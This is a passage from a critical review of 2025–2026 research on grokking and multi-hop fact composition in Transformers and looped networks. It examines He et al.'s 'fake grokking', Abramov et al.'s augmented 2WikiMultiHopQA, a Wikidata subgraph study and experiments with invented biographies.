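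*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) offers a possible reason for the delay in a one-layer Transformer. As the network memorises, its errors shrink, which weakens the signal that would train attention to focus on the informative parts of the input. Adding a penalty that steers attention towards the right positions removes the resulting plateau in theory, and it sped up grokking in experiments. Like the extra two-hop questions, the penalty shortens the wait by giving the network more information, but someone has to know the right answer in advance to supply it.

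### Late accuracy without a readable bridge

The "fake grokking" that He and colleagues reported came from a run that added the OOD facts only as second hops. Its training data included Sasha's mother's brother but not Malia's mother's birth year. Accuracy on Test-OO again rose late, but the bridge entity was not correctly recovered in the middle layers.

| OOD facts added to training chains | Accuracy on Test-OO | Bridge entity in middle layers | New fact as first hop |
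|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stable after 1 million steps | Consistent by about 300,000 steps | Often works at once |
| In both positions | Rises within 300,000 steps | Present whenever the answer is correct | Often works at once |
| As second hop only | Rises late | Not correctly recovered | Fails |

A late rise in accuracy is therefore poor evidence for a particular mechanism. Supporting the claim that a generalising circuit has formed requires examining the network's hidden states or testing it on something that distinguishes the two cases, such as new facts.

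"Fake" may still be too strong a word, because the network had never trained on the test questions and so could not have stored their answers one by one. It must somehow connect Malia's mother with what it learnt about Sasha's mother. This is possible because the single facts name Michelle as the mother of both.

The logit lens could miss such a connection if the bridge entity takes a form it can't decode or appears only in higher layers. In a network with causal attention that has learnt to complete "Malia, mother" with "Michelle", the top-layer state at "mother" must decode to "Michelle". If the name is missing from the middle layers, the network may retrieve it in a later layer.

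Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, give reasons to take both possibilities seriously. They trained looped networks on fictional biographies and measured how much of each fact they could read after each loop. Midway through the pass, a lens trained for each depth recovered more than the network's own output layer, which the logit lens uses. Training also affected when facts became readable. In networks trained only on their final output, facts became readable gradually, and later when there was more to store. In networks trained on their output at every loop, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop.

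They also ran a causal test, which He and colleagues' comparison lacks. They gave ten-hop questions to a looped network that Kohli and colleagues had released, and replaced only the part of a hidden state that represented the current entity. The replacement redirected later entities in the chain and the final answer. When the replacement represented the same entity but came from a different path, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5 per cent of cases. Bridge entities therefore affect the answer in at least one looped network. Running this test on the "fake grokked" network would show whether it has a hidden bridge or uses some other route.

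### Learning 2,000 new facts

If long training teaches a network a general rule for combining facts, the network should be able to apply that rule to facts it learns later. He et al. tested this by adding 2,000 new facts. Each gave an existing entity a relation it had not had before, so the network had no new names to learn.

They fine-tuned the trained networks for up to 40,000 steps on the new facts, 8,000 of the old ID facts, and the two-hop questions built from those old facts. The new facts appeared only as single facts, never in two-hop questions. In the Obama graph, two new facts might be (Craig, sister, Michelle) and (Michelle, university, Princeton). The first allows a two-hop question about the birth year of Craig's sister, and the second allows one about the university Barack's wife attended.

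Networks with a readable bridge entity could often answer the first kind of question as soon as they had learnt the new fact. They identified Michelle and completed the second hop using what they had already learnt. On the second kind, they still identified Michelle but couldn't get from her to Princeton, although they could state the fact linking the two when asked for it alone. According to He and colleagues, the networks would need either another grokking phase or many more training questions that used the new facts.

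The paper's strongest evidence against the value of waiting is that the network trained for a million steps did no better on a new batch of isolated facts than the one that had reached the same accuracy sooner with extra questions. Whatever the first network had learned in the long phase about using such facts as second hops did not carry over.

However, the test could easily miss a difference between the two networks. Both succeeded when the new fact came first and failed when it came second, so neither had much room to do better than the other. The fine-tuning also lasted only 40,000 steps, 4 per cent of the time the natural network needed to settle its answers about the original OOD facts. Zhang and colleagues found that looped networks eventually learn to use most isolated facts as second hops, so the failure may be temporary. Longer fine-tuning would show whether the second wait is shorter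 than the first, and whether it is shorter for the network that had already gone through one.

The network with "fake" grokking memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones, even when the new fact was the first hop. Unlike the logit-lens result, this one doesn't depend on how the bridge entity is represented, so it is better evidence that the network had learnt something more limited.

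Transfer can look much better when the facts stay the same and only the questions get longer. The variable-loop network of Kohli and colleagues was slow to learn short chains but then learnt longer ones quickly. Once it had learnt 20-hop chains, as few as 50 more training steps on 21-hop questions brought accuracy above 90 per cent. Kohli and colleagues take this as a sign that the hard part is discovering the rule. But their network had already practised its facts throughout long chains, whereas He and colleagues' new facts had never been in a chain. Long training may teach a network to repeat a step without enabling it to use every newly learnt fact in that step.

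### What one short paper can settle

The paper by He and colleagues appeared in the *Findings* of the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics and is nine pages long, including references and appendices. It covers one kind of architecture, one synthetic graph design and one value of φ, and it reports no repeated runs with different starting weights. Repeated runs matter because Kohli and colleagues found that looped networks can behave very differently depending on how they start.

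He et al. acknowledge that their findings may not extend to ordinary Transformers, and that they lacked the resources to search widely for other kinds of data that produce fake grokking. They also plot a run with OOD facts added only as first hops but do not discuss its result. That result would help show whether the missing bridge has to do with the second position or uneven practice in general.

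Their comparison is best understood as a counterexample. It shows that a network can learn a readable two-step pathway for particular facts without a million training steps, but it cannot show how often that is possible.

### The case for waiting

Someone who thinks the long phase matters could object that the faster network had an easier task. Once the OOD facts appear in training chains, they are no longer OOD in the original sense, and the test becomes another version of Test-II. Under Chang and colleagues' substitution account, a network could infer Malia's mother's brother from the fact that Malia's mother and Sasha's mother have the same birth year. The natural network had no chains about Malia's mother or Michelle's brother to match, so it may have succeeded by reusing one computation for both hops, which Chang and colleagues thought could go beyond such matching.

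He and colleagues can reply that both networks then handled new facts equally well, which is why the weakness of that test is important.

A more practical objection is that real data rarely uses every fact as both a first hop and a second hop. He et al. chose their extra questions by checking which facts the test would use. Someone training a model on ordinary text doesn't know which facts people will later want to combine, so they would have to include every fact in at least one chain as the first hop and in another as the second. Kohli et al. compare OOD facts to obscure knowledge that appears somewhere in a text but never helps answer a larger question. Long training may be the only option for such facts, and He et al. accept that it may be necessary when chains are scarce.

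Long training could also have benefits that accuracy on two-hop questions doesn't measure. Liang and Li (2026), in *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, studied how easily a network can forget selected training data. On a set of small photographs, one method needed 5 to 8 steps to remove 15 per cent of the data from a grokked network, compared with 15 to 20 for an earlier checkpoint. The advantage was marginal when they removed half the data. But the earlier checkpoint was also less accurate on the training images it was meant to keep, at about 79 per cent compared with 100 per cent for the grokked network. The result therefore shows a benefit of further training, but not that a network trained to the same accuracy without a delay would forget less easily.

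Even where chains are scarce, waiting may not be enough. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a looped network trained on all the single facts in two separate graphs, but on only a fifth of the two-hop chains in the first graph (a ratio of 2) and none in the second. The network learnt to answer some unseen questions, but its accuracy remained far from perfect, especially on the second graph.

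## Raising the ratio in a real question-answering dataset

In the synthetic experiments, researchers could set φ to any value, but a real dataset has a fixed ratio, which is usually low. In work presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, Abramov and colleagues tried to raise the ratio in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a public dataset, by having language models write extra facts and questions.

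The paper's abstract reports accuracy of 95–100 per cent on this dataset and claims that adding even false facts can help. But the high figure comes from yes/no questions about whether two places are in the same country. On chained questions about out-of-distribution (OOD) facts, the network answered 7 per cent correctly.

### The original dataset

Ho, Duong Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, describe how they built 2WikiMultiHopQA from Wikipedia articles and Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. They filled in templates to produce 192,606 questions of four types:

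| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | 86,979 | Who founded the company that distributed *La La Land*? |
| Comparison | 57,989 | Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln? |
| Bridge comparison | 40,160 | Which film has the director born first, *La La Land* or *Tenet*? |
| Inference | 7,478 | Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln? |

Abramov and colleagues used only composition and comparison questions, each of which comes with the two Wikidata triples that justify its answer. If no two questions share a triple, there is one inferred fact for every two atomic facts, so φ is 0.5. φ is this low because Ho and colleagues wrote few questions about each fact, and the same facts may support many more.

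The dataset was designed as a reading test. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, most of them irrelevant, and the model has to find the answer in the text. Abramov and colleagues instead used it to train a network to store the facts in its weights and answer without writing out any steps.

### Adding comparison questions

For the comparison task, they selected 120 facts about places in India, France, the United States, Canada and Russia, along with 60 questions. They then expanded this set in three steps:

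1. A language model wrote facts about new places in the same form, such as (Louvre Museum, country, France).
2. For a second version of the task, it turned each fact into a short paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.
3. The procedure paired the facts to make questions such as whether a landmark in Avignon and the Louvre are in the same country.

The result was 1,000 atomic facts and 8,000 questions, so φ rose to 8.

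The original 120 facts were enough to reach this ratio. If they concerned 120 different places, they allowed 120 × 119 ÷ 2 = 7,140 pairs, and a ratio of 8 requires only 960. Inventing new places does, however, make the task larger and provide more material for testing.

### Adding chains

Composition is harder to expand because two facts form a chain only if they share a bridge entity. Abramov and colleagues started with 200 atomic facts and 100 questions, leaving out questions with dates as answers. Their procedure had four steps:

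1. A language model extracted the entities and relations from the text and arranged them as a graph.
2. The procedure added new facts between entities, avoiding cycles.
3. It sampled paths through the enlarged graph.
4. A language model turned each path into an English question, such as why the father of Randal Plunkett, 19th Baron of Dunsany, died.

The paper describes the paths as two or three hops long, but it stores each one as three entities and two relations, enough for only two hops.

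| | Comparison | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts | 120 → 1,000 | 200 → 800 |
| Inferred facts | 60 → 8,000 | 100 → 5,000 |
| φ | 0.5 → 8 | 0.5 → 6.25 |
| Added share of final atomic facts | 88% | 75% |
| Added share of final inferred facts | 99% | 98% |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that all the original items stayed in the expanded sets. If so, nearly all the training questions were generated.

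The new composition graph must also have a very different shape from the old one. If the 5,000 questions are all different two-hop chains, the average fact leads to an entity with at least 6.25 facts. If the 800 facts were spread evenly, they could then cover only about 128 entities. Otherwise, a few large hubs would account for most of the chains.

### Training

Abramov and colleagues used a network with the same dimensions as Wang and colleagues' network. They trained it from random weights with AdamW, a batch size of 512 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. They set weight decay to 1, ten times the value in Wang and colleagues' main runs. At the initial learning rate, weight decay shrank every weight by one part in 20,000 per step, five times as much as in those runs.

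Training continued until OOD accuracy jumped, or for up to about 300,000 steps. The datasets are so small that a full run would cover the comparison data about 17,000 times and the composition data about 26,000 times. Wang and colleagues' longest run on chains made about 3,300 passes.

Each run took 48 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. Abramov and colleagues trained with three random seeds and reported the best result, which normally makes a method look better than it is. The effect should be small here because they report that results varied by only 1 to 2 per cent between runs.

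### Results on short facts

The table gives accuracy in per cent when the network trained on short triples:

| Training data | Comparison, ID | Comparison, OOD | Composition, ID | Composition, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 59 | Not reported | 3 |
| Expanded | 100 | 96 | 93 | 7 |

With the expanded data, OOD accuracy on comparison questions rose late in training, as in grokking, to 96 per cent. The network trained on the original data reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training data, but its OOD accuracy never jumped. It was only slightly better than chance, which is about 50 per cent if the yes/no answers were balanced, as Abramov and colleagues say they tried to ensure.

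However, this doesn't show that the ratio caused the improvement. The expanded set had 16 times the original ratio, but it also had eight times as many atomic facts and 133 times as many questions. A useful control would have been 8,000 questions about 16,000 facts, which keeps φ at 0.5 while matching the number of questions. Wang and colleagues' synthetic experiments are better evidence because they varied the size of the graph while holding the ratio constant.

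On composition questions, OOD accuracy rose only from 3 to 7 per cent, with no late jump. Some of these correct answers could be guesses, because real relations often have a few common answers. For example, a network that has learnt which causes of death are common will sometimes answer correctly how someone's father died without identifying the father.

The "95–100%" in the abstract therefore matches both comparison scores but neither composition score. The paper's summary for general readers, on the conference page, makes an even broader claim, that the approach lets models answer "complex, multi-step questions with impressive accuracy", and doesn't mention that chains failed out of distribution.

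The paper also compares its network with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-mini. They scored 87 and 88 per cent on comparison, and 25 and 32 per cent on composition. The small network beat both on comparison but did much worse on OOD composition. Averaged over the two tasks, its OOD score was 52 per cent, against 56 for GPT-4o and 60 for o1-mini. Its ID average was higher, at 97 per cent, but the large models' scores can't be divided into ID and OOD, as the paper acknowledges, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which facts they were trained on.

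### Why chains failed again

Wang and colleagues found the same split in synthetic data, where a network could compare isolated facts but couldn't use one as the second hop of a chain. The obstacle remains with real names, because nothing requires the upper layers to store a copy of a fact that appears in training only on its own.

Abramov and colleagues suggest that complex relations are harder to learn, and that composition may need "larger or more targeted augmentation". The synthetic results suggest that targeting matters more than size. On a random graph, accuracy on chains of two OOD facts stayed at zero even at φ = 18, so adding more chains about other facts is unlikely to help. But Venuto and Venuto closed the gap on their small graph without adding any chains, by repeating the single facts in the second-hop position. That method could be tried on the short triples here, where the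 researchers have a complete list of facts and control their format.

Too little training is an unlikely explanation, given the number of passes, and so is weak weight decay. Although the training software's default schedule lowers the learning rate steadily to zero, an unused weight would still lose more than 99.9 per cent of its size over 300,000 steps, about as much as in the 700,000 steps that Wang and colleagues' network needed for Test-II.

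The 93 per cent score on ID chains is harder to interpret. Abramov and colleagues define ID questions as those that reuse combinations of entities and relations from training, and OOD questions as those with entirely new combinations. An ID question could therefore be a new chain of familiar facts, as in Test-II, or something closer to a repeated training question. They describe the high ID score as a sign of "strong memorization of seen patterns".

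Zhang and colleagues interpret the result more favourably, as successful generalisation on Test-II and failure on Test-OO. This would agree with the synthetic experiments, in which networks learnt new chains of ID facts at a similar ratio. If the OOD questions were instead new chains of familiar facts, 7 per cent would mean the network hadn't learnt to chain facts at all. Zhang and colleagues' reading is more plausible, but the score would be much stronger evidence if the paper had reported separate results for training questions and unseen ID chains.

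The paper also lists successes on questions such as which painter was born in the same city as a company's founder. OOD accuracy was 7 per cent, so the network can only have answered such questions reliably when they were in distribution.

### Results on full paragraphs

Abramov and colleagues also trained the network on paragraphs instead of triples. On comparison questions, it learnt more slowly and reached decent ID accuracy, but its OOD accuracy improved only modestly. They attribute this to distracting text, ambiguous references and a "sparser effective φ".

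The last of these explanations is difficult to assess. Rewriting a fact as a paragraph doesn't change the number of facts or questions, so the ratio as they define it stays the same. They may mean that the network extracts fewer usable facts from the text, but testing this would require measuring how many individual facts it can recall. A network that hasn't learnt a fact from its paragraph will fail on comparisons that use it, whatever the ratio.

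Starting from random weights also makes the task harder, because the network had to learn to read English from roughly a thousand paragraphs while learning where each place is. Abramov and colleagues suggest trying a pretrained model, which would already have the language skills. But it may also have learnt where the Louvre is during pretraining, so researchers would need fictional places to be sure that it had learnt the fact from the new data.

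Ho and colleagues also checked 100 training questions from the original dataset and found eight in which the Wikipedia article did not match the Wikidata triple. In one such mismatch, the triple listed Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's husband, but the Wikipedia sentence said only that she headed a foundation named after him.

### Do false facts help?

Abramov and colleagues claim that adding even false facts to the dataset can strengthen the circuits used for reasoning, because these facts force the network to rely on the relations between entities instead of memorising.

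To test this, researchers would need to train networks on at least two datasets of the same size and ratio, one with true additions and one with false ones, and compare them on questions about the original, true facts. The experiments in the results section all compare the original data with an expanded set instead, so the ratio, the amount of data and the share of false facts change together. Any benefit could have come from the extra questions, with the false facts contributing nothing or even reducing the gain.

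The paper is also inconsistent about the risks of invented facts. It concludes that "factuality is not significantly compromised", yet leaves their effect on factual consistency to future work. Higher accuracy on comparison questions doesn't show that factuality is preserved, because a network can place two towns in the same wrong country and still correctly answer "yes" when asked whether they are in the same country.

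False facts need not prevent a network from learning to combine facts. Networks learn to chain and compare facts from Wang and colleagues' random graph, even though none of those facts is true of the real world. A network with random starting weights has no prior knowledge for a false statement to contradict. If the only fact it receives about Avignon is that the city is in Brazil, it can learn this as easily as the truth and use it in comparisons. False additions should therefore count towards the ratio in the same way as true ones.

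Truth could still matter indirectly, because false facts can contradict the original data. If the original data place the Louvre in France and a generated fact places it in Canada, the network can't give both answers to the same question, so the contradiction interferes with learning. False facts could also help if they break up patterns that let the network guess. In real data, most people have the same nationality as their father, so a network can often answer a question about the father's nationality without identifying him. Random additions would make this shortcut less reliable and favor looking up both who the father is and what his nationality is. This is a plausible version of the mechanism that Abramov and colleagues propose, but adding true facts that go against the pattern might work just as well.

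There is better evidence that fictional data can teach a related skill. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. One of their datasets consists of invented worlds of 25 people, with a short article about each person. A typical question asks for the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching.

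After training on 10,000 such questions, the smallest model's scores on real multi-hop benchmarks rose by 56 to 131 per cent. The benchmarks included 2WikiMultiHopQA in its original form, as a reading test. The other models also improved, but training on real questions from the benchmarks worked better.

These results don't directly support the claim about false facts. The models had all the relevant text in the prompt and wrote out their reasoning, so they didn't need to combine facts stored in their weights. The invented people also had no overlap with the real world, so training taught nothing false about a real person or place. Abramov and colleagues trained their network with supervised learning. When Kabra and colleagues used supervised training on worked solutions instead of reinforcement learning, their models improved on the invented worlds but not on the real benchmarks.

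### How real is the test?

The entities and question styles come from Wikipedia, which makes the study more realistic than one with arbitrary symbols. But the original material made up only 60 of the dataset's 57,989 comparison questions and 100 of its 86,979 composition questions, or about one in a thousand of each.

The comparison task is also much narrower than the dataset's own comparison questions. Ho and colleagues included comparisons of people's birth dates, occupations and citizenship, the release dates and directors of films, and the founding dates of magazines and schools. Abramov and colleagues compared places only by country. If the expanded set still had five countries, the network had to sort 1,000 places into five groups and check whether two places were in the same group. Wang and colleagues' synthetic comparison task was broader, with 20 attributes, 20 possible values for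 each and three possible answers.

The comparison task has only one relation, so it also avoids the problem of uneven ratios across relations. Each place appears in 16 questions on average. The composition task has several relations, and its average ratio of 6.25 doesn't show whether the ratio was high enough for each one.

For these reasons, the scores are not comparable with published results on 2WikiMultiHopQA, although the abstract describes them as "matching or exceeding" the best. The standard test has 12,576 questions of all four types and supplies the paragraphs. Ho and colleagues measured human accuracy at 91 per cent on a sample of 100 questions, counting the best of three answers to each. The network's 96 per cent was on yes/no questions about countries, so it does not show that the network outperformed people on the benchmark.

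The comparison result is still useful because it shows that late generalisation can occur with real names and a relation taken from a real dataset, at least in a small set made up mostly of generated facts. Abramov and colleagues call their experiments a "proof-of-concept", which is a fairer description than the abstract's claim about the whole dataset.

### Criticism and unanswered questions

No independent group appears to have published a replication. When a reader asked for the code on the paper's discussion page, an author indicated that it still needed cleaning up before release. The same author wrote that the results had "some caveats" and that the method was "not straightforward to apply". Without the code and the generated data, other researchers can't easily check how many of the added facts were false or how the test questions differed from the training questions.

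In *Position*, presented at the same conference, Jeffares and van der Schaar questioned the practical value of research on surprising phenomena in deep learning, including grokking. They argue that in many prominent cases there is little evidence that such phenomena occur in real applications. Abramov and colleagues made one of the few attempts to supply that evidence for factual inference. But their clearest success came only after they added far more generated data than the real sample contained, so it provides little evidence about whether grokking occurs in datasets that haven't been modified to induce it.

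Abramov and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles to wider use. Real graphs are often sparse and disconnected, which limits the number of chains. Rare relations are hard to expand, and the network can confuse entities that share a name. They warn that invented facts could overwrite true ones, which would be unacceptable in medicine or law, and suggest adding only facts that meet accuracy constraints. Long training also takes a lot of compute, and they have not tested the method on text outside Wikipedia.

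They expect longer chains to need a higher ratio and perhaps more training. Yao and colleagues' synthetic experiments suggest the increase could be very large, since four-hop questions on their larger graph needed a ratio of about 250. With 800 atomic facts, a ratio of 250 would mean writing 200,000 questions, more than 2WikiMultiHopQA contains.

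## Tests on a Wikidata subgraph and on natural-language biographies

Abramov and colleagues raised φ by having language models write new facts. Zhang and colleagues instead obtained a high φ from existing facts by searching Wikidata5M, a large extract of Wikidata, for a region where facts form many chains. Looped Transformers trained on this region correctly answered about two-thirds of the questions that chain two OOD facts.

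Another 2026 study, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, described invented people in English. Its ordinary Transformers learnt the single facts about everyone but could answer two-hop questions only about people who had appeared in two-hop text.

### Finding a region with many chains

An entity is useful as a bridge if many facts lead to it and many start from it. Zhang and colleagues gave each person in Wikidata5M a score based on these two counts:

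score(e) = in(e) × out(e) ÷ (in(e) + out(e)).

The score is always lower than the smaller of the two counts. A person with 50 incoming and 50 outgoing facts scores 25, while a person with 1,000 incoming and two outgoing scores just under 2.

They took the 100 people with the highest scores, added all their neighbours in the graph, and kept every fact linking two of these entities. The resulting subgraph had 14,995 entities, 176 relations and 16,184 atomic facts. About 95 per cent of the facts (15,375) were ID, as in their random graph, and the other 809 were OOD.

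After filtering, the ID facts formed enough chains for a ratio φ of 9.6. Zhang and colleagues trained on 110,700 of these chains, which lowered φ to 7.2, the value in their symbolic experiments. Although φ matches, training covered about 75 per cent of the available ID–ID questions here, compared with 38 per cent in the random graph, so Test-II is probably easier here.

### Filters against guessing

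Real facts follow patterns that let a network guess. If most films in a graph have American directors, "United States" is a good answer to any question about the citizenship of a film's director. Zhang and colleagues used three filters to make such guesses less successful:

- They removed chains that return to their starting point, such as Barack's wife's husband.
- For each pair of relations, they limited any one answer to 20 per cent of the chains they kept.
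- They dropped relation pairs with fewer than 10 different answers.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 chains about directors' citizenship end in the United States and the other 300 are spread thinly over many countries. The second filter would keep only 75 of the 700, so that they make up 20 per cent of the 375 chains left. A network that always gave the most common answer for a relation pair would then be right at most about 20 per cent of the time.

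These filters don't stop a network from guessing the answer from the first entity. Michelle is the mother of both Sasha and her sister Malia, so a network could name Sasha's sister's mother from the single fact (Sasha, mother, Michelle) without identifying Malia. A graph centred on people probably contains many such chains.

### Results on the four splits

Zhang and colleagues trained two looped networks on the Wikidata facts, one in the style of GPT-2 and one in the style of Llama. The table gives their accuracy in per cent:

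| Looped network | Test-II | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama style | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

Both networks handled new chains of ID facts almost perfectly, and an OOD fact in the first position hardly lowered their scores. OOD facts in the second position lowered them more, as in the symbolic experiments. Test-OO had only 480 questions, and the two networks differed by about 20 correct answers on it, which is too few to show that one design is better.

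Moving from the random graph to real facts didn't have a consistent effect on accuracy. The GPT-2-style network's accuracy fell from 97 to 79 per cent on Test-IO and from 84 to 66 per cent on Test-OO. The Llama-style network also did worse on Test-IO, but its accuracy on Test-OO rose from 54 to 62 per cent.

### The missing baseline

All these results come from looped networks. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for an ordinary Transformer trained on the Wikidata facts, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from looping. On random graphs, the comparison was simple because ordinary networks stayed at or near zero on Test-OO.

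An ordinary network might score well above zero on the Wikidata questions by guessing from the first entity. If it reached 30 per cent on Test-OO, looping would add 36 percentage points for the GPT-2-style network instead of 66. The gain would probably still be large, since the filters remove the most obvious shortcut, but measuring it would require a baseline.

The paper also gives only final accuracies for this dataset, with no training curves. The networks may have learnt to infer long after memorising their training data, or at about the same time. The experiment therefore shows that looped networks can chain real facts, but not that grokking occurs when they are trained on such facts.

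The Wikidata result also doesn't show how the networks reach their answers. Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy for Wikidata, which can't show whether a network forms a readable bridge entity or uses a shortcut. They write that the results confirm that the convergence of hidden states is "not an artifact of symbolic data", but they measured that convergence only in networks trained on the random graph.

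The paper describes the questions as natural language but gives no sentence templates, and its account of the dataset covers only the graph. It also doesn't explain how it handles people with several children or jobs. The near-perfect scores on Test-II suggest that most questions had a single accepted answer, or that any correct answer counted.

### A region built around hubs

The subgraph has only about 1.08 facts per entity, so its chains depend on hubs. By comparison, *A Benchmark for Semi-Inductive Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (Kochsiek and Gemulla, 2023) trains on a version of Wikidata5M with about 4.5 facts per entity.

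Apart from the 100 central people, the subgraph has 14,895 entities, and each needs at least one fact linking it to a central person. If the published counts describe the same version of the graph, these links make up at least 92 per cent of all facts. The graph therefore resembles 100 overlapping stars, and most chains probably run from one neighbour of a central person, through that person, to another neighbour.

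In the random graph, any of 2,000 entities could be the bridge, and each was the bridge in about 137 training questions. If nearly all the Wikidata chains pass through the central people, each of them is the bridge in about 1,100. The network then has far fewer bridge entities to represent and far more training questions for each. This may help explain the high accuracy on Test-OI, where the network has to identify a central person from an OOD fact and then use an in-distribution fact about that person.

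The central people are also very unusual. Wikidata5M already covers only the most common entities in Wikidata, and Kochsiek and Gemulla found that 39 per cent of its entities are human. That is about 1.8 million people, of whom Zhang and colleagues chose roughly one in 18,000.

Most Wikidata entries have much less information. *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026) describes Wikidata as scale-free, with a few hubs that have far more links than other entries. The level of detail also varies with the subject. In the paper's comparison of oil paintings, 48 per cent of the Brazilian ones but none of the French ones fell into a group of barely developed entries.

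Sparse entries can appear in a hub-centred subgraph, but mostly at the ends of chains. For example, a little-known painting might lead to a famous painter and then to the painter's birthplace. Chains that pass through someone with two or three recorded facts would be rare, though they are more typical of Wikidata and give a network much less training on each bridge. Success on the subgraph is therefore weak evidence about the rest of Wikidata, even though the facts are real.

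The test is also easier because the OOD facts are a small share of the total and are mixed in with ID facts about the same people. A central person can therefore serve as the bridge in training even if some facts about that person are OOD. *DiscoLoop* uses a stricter two-graph test, in which the OOD facts share no entities with the ID facts. A standard looped network correctly answered 71.1 per cent of unseen questions about the first graph but only 8.3 per cent of those about the second. That test's low ratio of 2 may also have contributed.

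### Biographies of invented people

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* uses the same kind of separation in English. The researchers invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. They also gave each person one friend and one enemy, which makes it possible to ask when someone's friend was born.

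They divided the people into two groups of 50,000, keeping each person's friends and enemies in the same group as that person. The network trained on short biographies of everyone, in five wordings with the facts in varying order. Earlier research had found this variety necessary for a network to recall single facts reliably. For the exposed group, pretraining also included two-hop statements. No one in the held-out group appeared in such a statement, whether as the first person, the bridge or the answer.

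After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the network on questions about three-quarters of the exposed group. They then tested it on questions about the remaining quarter and about the held-out group. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Without any two-hop text in pretraining, the network correctly answered 97 per cent of single-fact questions about held-out people, but only 1 per cent of two-hop questions. Larger networks did no better on two-hop questions about these people. GPT-2 models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters all scored 1 per cent, despite scoring at least 93 per cent on single-fact questions.

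### Nine ways to add text

The researchers tried nine additions to the pretraining text about the exposed group. These differed in two respects. Some were English sentences, while others were structured lines that labelled the person, the relation and the value. The two-hop statements could also be implicit or explicit, depending on whether they named the bridge entity:

- **Implicit:** "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford."
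- **Explicit:** "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford."

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the smallest network. The exposed column covers people whose questions the researchers left out of fine-tuning.

| Text added for the exposed group | Exposed, two-hop | Held out, single fact | Held out, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 97 | 1 |
| Single facts as structured lines | 8 | 97 | 1 |
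| Implicit sentences | 62 | 75 | 1 |
| Explicit sentences | 8 | 89 | 1 |
| Implicit structured lines | 79 | 40 | 1 |
| Explicit structured lines | 8 | 38 | 2 |
| Both kinds of structured line | 79 | 50 | 1 |
| Both kinds of sentence | 73 | 79 | 1 |
| Both kinds of each | 83 | 83 | 1 |
| All of the above | 79 | 80 | 1 |

Accuracy on the exposed group ranged from 8 to 83 per cent, while accuracy on two-hop questions about the held-out group never rose above 2 per cent. Some rows are weak evidence because the network had also forgotten many of the single facts. A network that knows only 40 per cent of them will often lack one of the two facts it needs to answer a question. The researchers attribute the forgetting to the smaller share of biographies in each batch, since two-hop text took up 70 per cent of most mixtures.

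A separate analysis deals with that problem by counting only two-hop questions for which the network answered both single hops correctly. In the held-out group, the network still got none of these questions right with any of the nine additions, so missing knowledge can't explain the failure.

### Why naming the friend did not help

Explicit statements give both steps of the inference, but on their own they left two-hop accuracy at 8 per cent, the same as with no added text. That 8 per cent is probably guesswork, because the score counts only the first token of the answer, and a guess at the month of a birthday is right about one time in twelve. When the researchers counted only questions with two known facts, the score for explicit statements was zero.

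The researchers suggest that naming the bridge encourages the network to learn direct associations, whereas implicit statements match the test more closely. Because the explicit sentence names the friend first, the network has to predict "Delia Crane" from "Marcus Halloway's friend", then "Ashford" from text that already includes Delia's name. Both are single-fact lookups. The sentence doesn't train the network to find "Ashford" when Delia's name is missing, which the question requires. Explicit text would suit a network that could write the friend's name before answering, but this test required an immediate answer.

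Logit-lens readings support this explanation. The researchers measured the probability of the friend's name at the word "friend" in each question, using only single-token names. Explicit statements raised this probability far above chance, and it climbed steadily towards the output layer. The network was apparently predicting the name as the next word rather than storing it in a middle layer for a second lookup. The readings were nearly the same for exposed and held-out people.

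The pattern reversed with implicit structured lines. The friend's name never became readable through the lens, yet the network answered 79 per cent of the two-hop questions about exposed people. It may have represented the friend in a form the lens couldn't decode, or it may not have used the friend at all.

### Recall or inference?

The second possibility is more likely than the high scores suggest. The researchers left the test questions about exposed people out of fine-tuning, but the two-hop statements in pretraining covered the whole exposed group. A network trained on "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" can store that conclusion as a separate fact. To answer a test question about where his friend was born, the network only has to recall that fact.

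The test on exposed people shows that the network can use a stored conclusion in a new form, which is useful but doesn't require combining facts. It is therefore not equivalent to Test-II, whose answers never appear in training. The researchers similarly suggest that the added text creates associations tied to particular people instead of a reusable method.

Two other results support the same conclusion. With the most successful mixture, the network correctly named a test person's friend only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent without added text, but it answered 83 per cent of two-hop questions correctly. These figures may have been scored differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. The same network answered just 4 per cent of three-hop questions correctly, although an ordinary Transformer might also fail on these because its upper layers lack the necessary facts.

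The data may not have favoured inference. Each person has eight facts, two of which lead to another person with eight facts. This gives 16 two-hop facts for every eight atomic facts, so φ can't exceed 2. The researchers say that devoting 70 per cent of each batch to two-hop text puts their experiments in the "high-supervision regime" of earlier studies. But φ depends on the number of distinct facts, not on how often the network trains on them. Repeating the same two-hop facts gives the network more practice at recalling them without adding to what a memorising circuit has to store.

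### Exposure and training time

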